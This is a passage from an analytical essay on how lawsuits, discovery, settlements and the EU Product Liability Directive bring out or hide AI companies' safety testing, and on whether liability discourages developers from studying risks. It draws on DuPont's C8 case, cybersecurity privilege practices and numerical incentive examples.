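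Corley cited the media coverage as a reason not to seal everything, so journalism helped open the court file. The logs will still let people check the reporting against a much fuller record. But they may not show whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account, a question Follman says the company has refused to answer. OpenAI's internal moderation records might show this, and the plaintiffs can ask for them in discovery.

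The office of British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also tried to get information about the attack, asking OpenAI in February about its policies and its chatbot's exchanges with the attacker. OpenAI didn't comply, so the office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce documents. By the end of October OpenAI had asked a Canadian court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

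The commissioner knew what to ask and had the legal power to demand it, yet was still waiting after eight months. This is some evidence that regulators can struggle even when they know what to ask. But OpenAI resisted disclosure in both places, and we can't infer how regulators usually fare from one dispute between a provincial office and a foreign company.

The *Raine* complaint's claims that OpenAI rushed its safety testing also came before any discovery in that case. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general cited whistleblowers' warnings and the company's own admissions when they sued OpenAI in October 2026. For now, most of what the public knows about OpenAI's internal decisions in these cases comes from employees, journalists and the company itself.

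### What stays hidden

A lawsuit can't begin until someone has suffered harm, and there is no discovery if the judge dismisses it early. Many companies' terms of service also require users to take disputes to an arbitrator, who may allow little discovery and usually holds hearings in private. People who never accepted the terms, such as the victims of an attack by a chatbot user, can usually still go to court.

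Lawsuits are also slow. More than six years passed between the crash in *Benavides* and the verdict. An AI company may replace its models several times in that period, so a jury could learn about the testing of a system that nobody uses any more.

Protective orders often stop plaintiffs from passing on what they find. Reuters' *How secrecy in U.S. courts hobbles regulators* examined some of the largest product cases in federal courts over 20 years and identified 55 in which judges had sealed information about public health and safety. The protective order specifically allowed the parties to share information with regulators in only three of them. The public filings in the 55 cases contained no sign that regulators had asked for any information, so secrecy orders may not be the only obstacle.

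Settlements keep more information private. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that Tesla quietly settled a suit over a fatal 2023 crash that had prompted a defect investigation. Burch and Lahav describe a "secrecy premium", the extra money a defendant will pay to keep damaging information quiet. Public trials are rare. Engstrom calculates that only 0.7% of federal civil cases that ended in the year to September 2019 went to trial.

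The evidence that does come out may also be misleading. Plaintiffs' lawyers are trying to win, so they will quote one alarmed message and ignore fifty reassuring test results. The company can file the reassuring results itself, but it too will choose what helps its case. The public first read about Project Mercury in a brief that Meta's opponents wrote.

Burch and Lahav think judges can deal with some of the secrecy by tailoring confidentiality to the public interest in each case. Corley's order, for example, kept the weapons advice out of public view and opened most of the rest. In a suit over self-harm, a judge could protect users' names, let regulators see all the safety tests and publish the results that are relevant to the danger. This would take more of judges' time, and it wouldn't help if the company settled before handing anything over.

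Plaintiffs can insist on disclosure themselves when they settle. Nine families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School settled with the gunmaker Remington for $73 million in 2022. The settlement also required Remington to release thousands of pages of internal documents. The families' lawyer said they could have settled sooner without that demand. Many injured people can't wait that long, and it seems unfair to rely on them to inform everyone else.

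### Europe's combination of the two

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court ordered it to disclose. The directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order disclosure if a claimant presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, but it must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets.

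Suppose a family in France sues a chatbot company and the court orders it to hand over its self-harm tests. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot is defective. The company can try to rebut that presumption, and the family must still prove their loss and, in general, that the defect caused it. The presumption gives companies a reason to cooperate, and it may matter more in Europe than it would in the United States, because many European courts offer nothing like American discovery.

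But a company with very damaging files might prefer to accept the presumption. The family would be closer to compensation, and nobody outside the company would learn what the tests found. The directive also doesn't make a company run tests for a claimant. According to its recitals, which explain how to read the rules, a defendant may have to create new documents, but only by compiling or classifying evidence it already has.

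## The case that liability discourages companies from studying risks

Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits gives AI developers a reason not to test for risks. If he is right, companies may learn less about risk because plaintiffs could later obtain their findings. Courts can penalise a company for hiding a test result, but plaintiffs can't use discovery to obtain results from a test the company never ran.

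### Why a test can be bad for the company that runs it

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to measure how often its chatbot encourages self-harm in conversations that go on for weeks. If the tests show a problem, the developer can try to fix it, but the fix might only partly work, and a user might later die. The test results would then help the family show that the chatbot can cause this kind of harm, which they might otherwise struggle to prove. The results would also show that the developer knew about the danger, so a jury could add punitive damages.

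Without the test, the family would have a weaker case. A company that cared only about profit might therefore decide not to test. If it came across the problem by accident, it might avoid looking further or putting much in writing. Ramakrishnan accepts that companies have commercial reasons to avoid bad news about their products even if nobody sues, but he claims that lawsuits can make those reasons stronger.

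Test results can also help a company defend itself in a negligence case. In its answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including on mental health, and that the model had passed. But a company that wants this defense has more reason to run tests it expects to pass than tests that might reveal a problem it can't fix.

Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse for AI than for other products. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods answer to federal agencies that can demand tests, reports or recalls, which partly offsets the fear of lawsuits. He says AI developers have no such regulator, which is a little too strong now that California has SB 53, though that law covers only catastrophic risks. He also points out that most of the expertise is inside the companies, so society relies on them to work out how a model might escape human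 control or help someone make a biological weapon.

He used to be more hopeful about tort law. In a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, *Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI*, he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. In 2026 he writes that they are now emerging, and he wants rules that make developers investigate risks before anyone gets hurt, with tort law as a backstop. He attributes his change of mind to the technology becoming more dangerous, and doesn't say he has seen lawsuits stop companies from testing.

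### Why strict liability might not help

Strict liability doesn't depend on carelessness, so evidence that a company knew of a danger should matter less. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would make companies much more willing to study their risks. Juries could still award punitive damages, and they would probably award more for pain and suffering if they thought the company had behaved badly. Legislators could abolish both kinds of damages, but he thinks companies might then take too little care.

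Victims would still have to prove that the product caused their injury. If they don't have to prove fault, causation is often the main issue left to dispute, and evidence of it becomes more financially damaging to the company.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers. If a criminal uses it for a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to show which model the criminal used. If people could use the model only through the developer's servers, the developer could keep logs. Because victims have to prove causation, the developer has a reason to publish the weights, even when that makes misuse more likely. Under negligence, the developer has to worry that a jury will find the publication itself careless. Ramakrishnan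 argues that strict liability provides no such check.

The example shows how a company might avoid creating records of harm, which is different from avoiding research. Outside researchers can study a model closely once they have its weights. The public might therefore learn more about the model's capabilities but less about how people have used it.

### An illustration with numbers

A hypothetical example shows why a company might skip a test that society would want it to run. A product has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. A test that would find the flaw costs $1 million, and fixing the flaw costs $30 million.

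If the company tests, it pays $1 million for the test and has a 10% chance of paying $30 million for the fix, for an expected cost of $4 million. Testing prevents $10 million in expected harm, so society gains $6 million on average.

If the company doesn't test, victims may be unable to prove that the product harmed them. Suppose they succeed 20% of the time. The company's expected liability is then $2 million (10% × 20% × $100 million), half the $4 million cost of testing. A company that looks only at its own costs won't test unless the victims' chance of success rises above 40%. A switch from negligence to strict liability would change its decision only if it raised that chance above 40%.

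### What happened with chemicals

The argument is older than AI. Ramakrishnan cites a 1997 article by Wendy Wagner, *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, on the perverse incentives that arise when victims of toxic products have to prove causation. In *Commons Ignorance*, Wagner similarly complained that most environmental statutes don't require companies to research the harm they may be causing, and that a company that volunteers unfavorable findings is more likely to face fines and restrictions than to be rewarded. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) adds that some companies find it cheaper to control the research on a harmful product than to stop selling it.

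*The Data Gap* (Cecot 2020) cites a government report's figure of more than 80,000 industrial substances with no reliable information on their harms. But Wagner and Cecot mainly analyse laws and incentives, and we can't tell from the missing research how much more companies would have done if nobody could sue them.

Alexandra Lahav's *The Knowledge Remedy* describes the lawsuits over C8, a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon. In 1999 Earl Tennant, a farmer whose cattle were dying, sued DuPont over a landfill next to his land. He had never heard of C8, and his lawyer needed many months of discovery to learn that it existed. DuPont's records showed that the company had known since the 1980s that C8 might cause cancer. It had discussed the risks and decided not to study them further because the chemical was so useful and profitable.

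Tennant's lawsuit brought out what DuPont knew, but DuPont had chosen not to find out how much illness C8 was causing. Lahav describes a mostly commercial motive for that choice. DuPont may also have feared lawsuits, but we can't tell from this history how much that fear influenced its choice.

In theory, liability can also push a company to test more. Frances Xu Lee (2026), in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, models a seller whose product has a harm that nobody can discover until some customers have suffered it. Under strict liability with ordinary compensation, the seller has a reason to test too much in secret, so that it can drop or fix the product and make the public less likely to notice the harm. It also has a reason to test too little, because a whistleblower might leak a bad result. The model doesn't show which incentive would be stronger for an AI developer.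 But a developer might respond to liability by learning more and telling nobody, a possibility that Ramakrishnan's argument leaves out.

### Lawyers who don't want a written report

The best evidence about record-keeping comes from cybersecurity. When attackers break into a company's network, the company often hires investigators to find out how. If customers later sue, their lawyers will want to see what the investigators wrote. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews about this with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators between 2020 and 2022.

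None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. Many had become more cautious after a 2020 ruling about a data breach at Capital One made them doubt that they could keep such reports out of discovery. One lawyer estimated that clients received written reports about 75% of the time before the ruling and at most 25% of the time after it.

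That is fairly direct evidence that people write less down when they expect an opponent to read it. Writing less down can also hurt the companies themselves. Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that, without a report, staff had nothing to check their progress against and found it harder to persuade managers to pay for better security. Investigations that made the company look good were more likely to end in a report, so the worst failures could be the least documented.

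The interviewees were less worried about tests done before an attack. Some lawyers toned down alarming assessments, and a few feared that clients would avoid thorough checks. But most interviewees thought the benefits of preventing an attack far outweighed the legal risk of having the results on file.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or exactly what causes it. If AI companies behaved the same way, they would keep testing but leave less for plaintiffs to find. However, a company that tests its own network is protecting itself from attack, whereas a developer that looks for harm to its users is partly protecting other people. The developer has less to gain from testing, so legal risk might deter it more easily.

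*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) predicts that liability could lead AI companies' insurers to bring in lawyers and insist on symbolic safeguards, without making the systems much safer. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that insurers may avoid collecting details of incidents if plaintiffs could obtain them. Without those details, insurers would find it harder to learn which precautions work, as Sharkey hopes they will.

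### Whether AI developers have done this

All of this evidence comes from other industries. Ramakrishnan's argument includes no example of an AI developer that dropped a test or stopped keeping a record because of a lawsuit. Schwarcz and Wolff don't give one either, and they present their view as a prediction. Meta's decision to end Project Mercury concerned social media, so it is only a comparison.

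Some signs suggest that AI companies have not stopped studying risks. Ramakrishnan himself suggests that the industry takes some risks seriously partly because people can sue it. OpenAI agreed to let in outside evaluators when it was already facing many lawsuits.

But it is hard to find evidence of a test that never happened. If a company's lawyers advised against a study, their advice would probably be privileged, and the company could refuse to hand it over in discovery. So the lack of examples doesn't count for much either way. Comparing what developers tested and recorded before and after the first chatbot suits would be more informative.

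### Making ignorance more expensive

Courts can already hold a company liable for a danger it should have known about, and Sharkey's duty to keep monitoring a product after sale would make it harder to defend a decision to stop looking. But, as in the DES case, it is hard to prove that the missing tests would have made a difference. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI, argues that this will be especially hard with AI models because they are so opaque.

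Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the burden of proof in such situations. For example, it is hard to prove that someone would have obeyed a warning they never received, so judges have come to presume that they would have. A court could similarly presume that a test the company never ran would have found the flaw. Cecot discusses shifting the burden of proof on causation in cases about toxic substances.

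In the numerical example, suppose a rule like this lets victims win 80% of the time if the company didn't test. The company's expected liability without testing then rises from $2 million to $8 million. Testing and fixing still costs $4 million, so the company tests.

That result depends on the fix working completely, and AI developers often can't remove a dangerous behaviour altogether. Suppose the $30 million fix only halves the harm, and victims can always prove their case with the test result. Testing now costs the company $9 million on average: $1 million for the test, $3 million for the fix and $5 million in damages. Not testing costs $8 million. The company won't test, although society would be $1 million better off if it did.

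One way to avoid this problem is to treat a company more leniently if it tested properly. Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, study how liability could make firms investigate dangerous products before launch, including by taking account of the evidence they gathered. Lee finds that immunity for harm nobody could have known about would remove the distortions in her model. The alternative, having courts tailor punitive damages to the circumstances, would be complicated. But immunity would leave the earliest victims without compensation and give AI companies a strong incentive to argue that their models' behaviour was unknowable.

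Courts can also make a company pay for the missing research. Lahav calls this a "knowledge remedy" and would apply it after a court finds misconduct. After Tennant's suit, DuPont's neighbours sued over their drinking water, and a judge ordered the company to pay for blood tests. An appeals court reversed the order because it made DuPont pay for the other side's evidence. The research happened only because DuPont later agreed to it in a settlement.

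Researchers collected blood samples and information from about 69,000 people, and a panel of independent scientists looked for links between C8 and disease. DuPont promised not to dispute that C8 could cause any disease for which the panel found a probable link. If the panel found no link, the residents would give up their claims. Cecot reports that the study linked C8 to six diseases and helped prompt regulators to act. She says the study cost $20 million, while Lahav says the settlement committed DuPont to spend $107 million on it.

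In this case, litigation clearly produced new knowledge, and about 3,500 people went on to file injury claims. Cecot says such outcomes are rare, however. She proposes letting people sue to have the research done when they have been exposed to a substance that nobody has reliably studied. She recognises the danger of ordering expensive studies too readily, and mentions a company that went bankrupt after paying for a $12 million analysis.

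Some of the research could be much quicker for a chatbot. A court could make the developer give independent experts access to the model and pay them to run thousands of simulated conversations. Learning how chatbots affect people's mental health would still require studies of real users. If a court had to find misconduct first, as Lahav proposes, it might have little evidence against a company that hadn't looked for risks or written anything down.

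Ramakrishnan suggests several penalties that legislators could add. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it hadn't discovered and disclosed the harmful incident, or hadn't taken reasonable steps to do so. It could also pay extra for failing to hire independent experts to look for that kind of risk, and after a catastrophe its directors and officers could be personally liable for that failure. The developer could also face penalties if it hadn't taken a precaution that a comparable company took and that might have prevented the catastrophe.

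Ramakrishnan doubts that these penalties would be enough. They apply only if someone wins a lawsuit. In the earlier example, if victims of an untested product win 20% of the time, total damages would have to exceed $200 million, twice the harm, before testing became cheaper. A company with only $150 million couldn't pay that much, so the threat wouldn't persuade it to test. Some AI risks could bankrupt even the largest developers, and once a company expects to lose everything, higher damages give it no more reason to be careful. Ramakrishnan also worries that a developer facing ruin might take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

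He therefore wants regulation as well as lawsuits, but regulation can also reward ignorance. According to Cecot, US companies generally don't have to give the Environmental Protection Agency toxicity data on the industrial substances they use unless they have reason to believe a substance is harmful. A company can therefore avoid the requirement by not studying whether its substances are harmful. To avoid the same problem, an AI law would have to require tests from every large developer, including those with no reason yet to suspect a danger.
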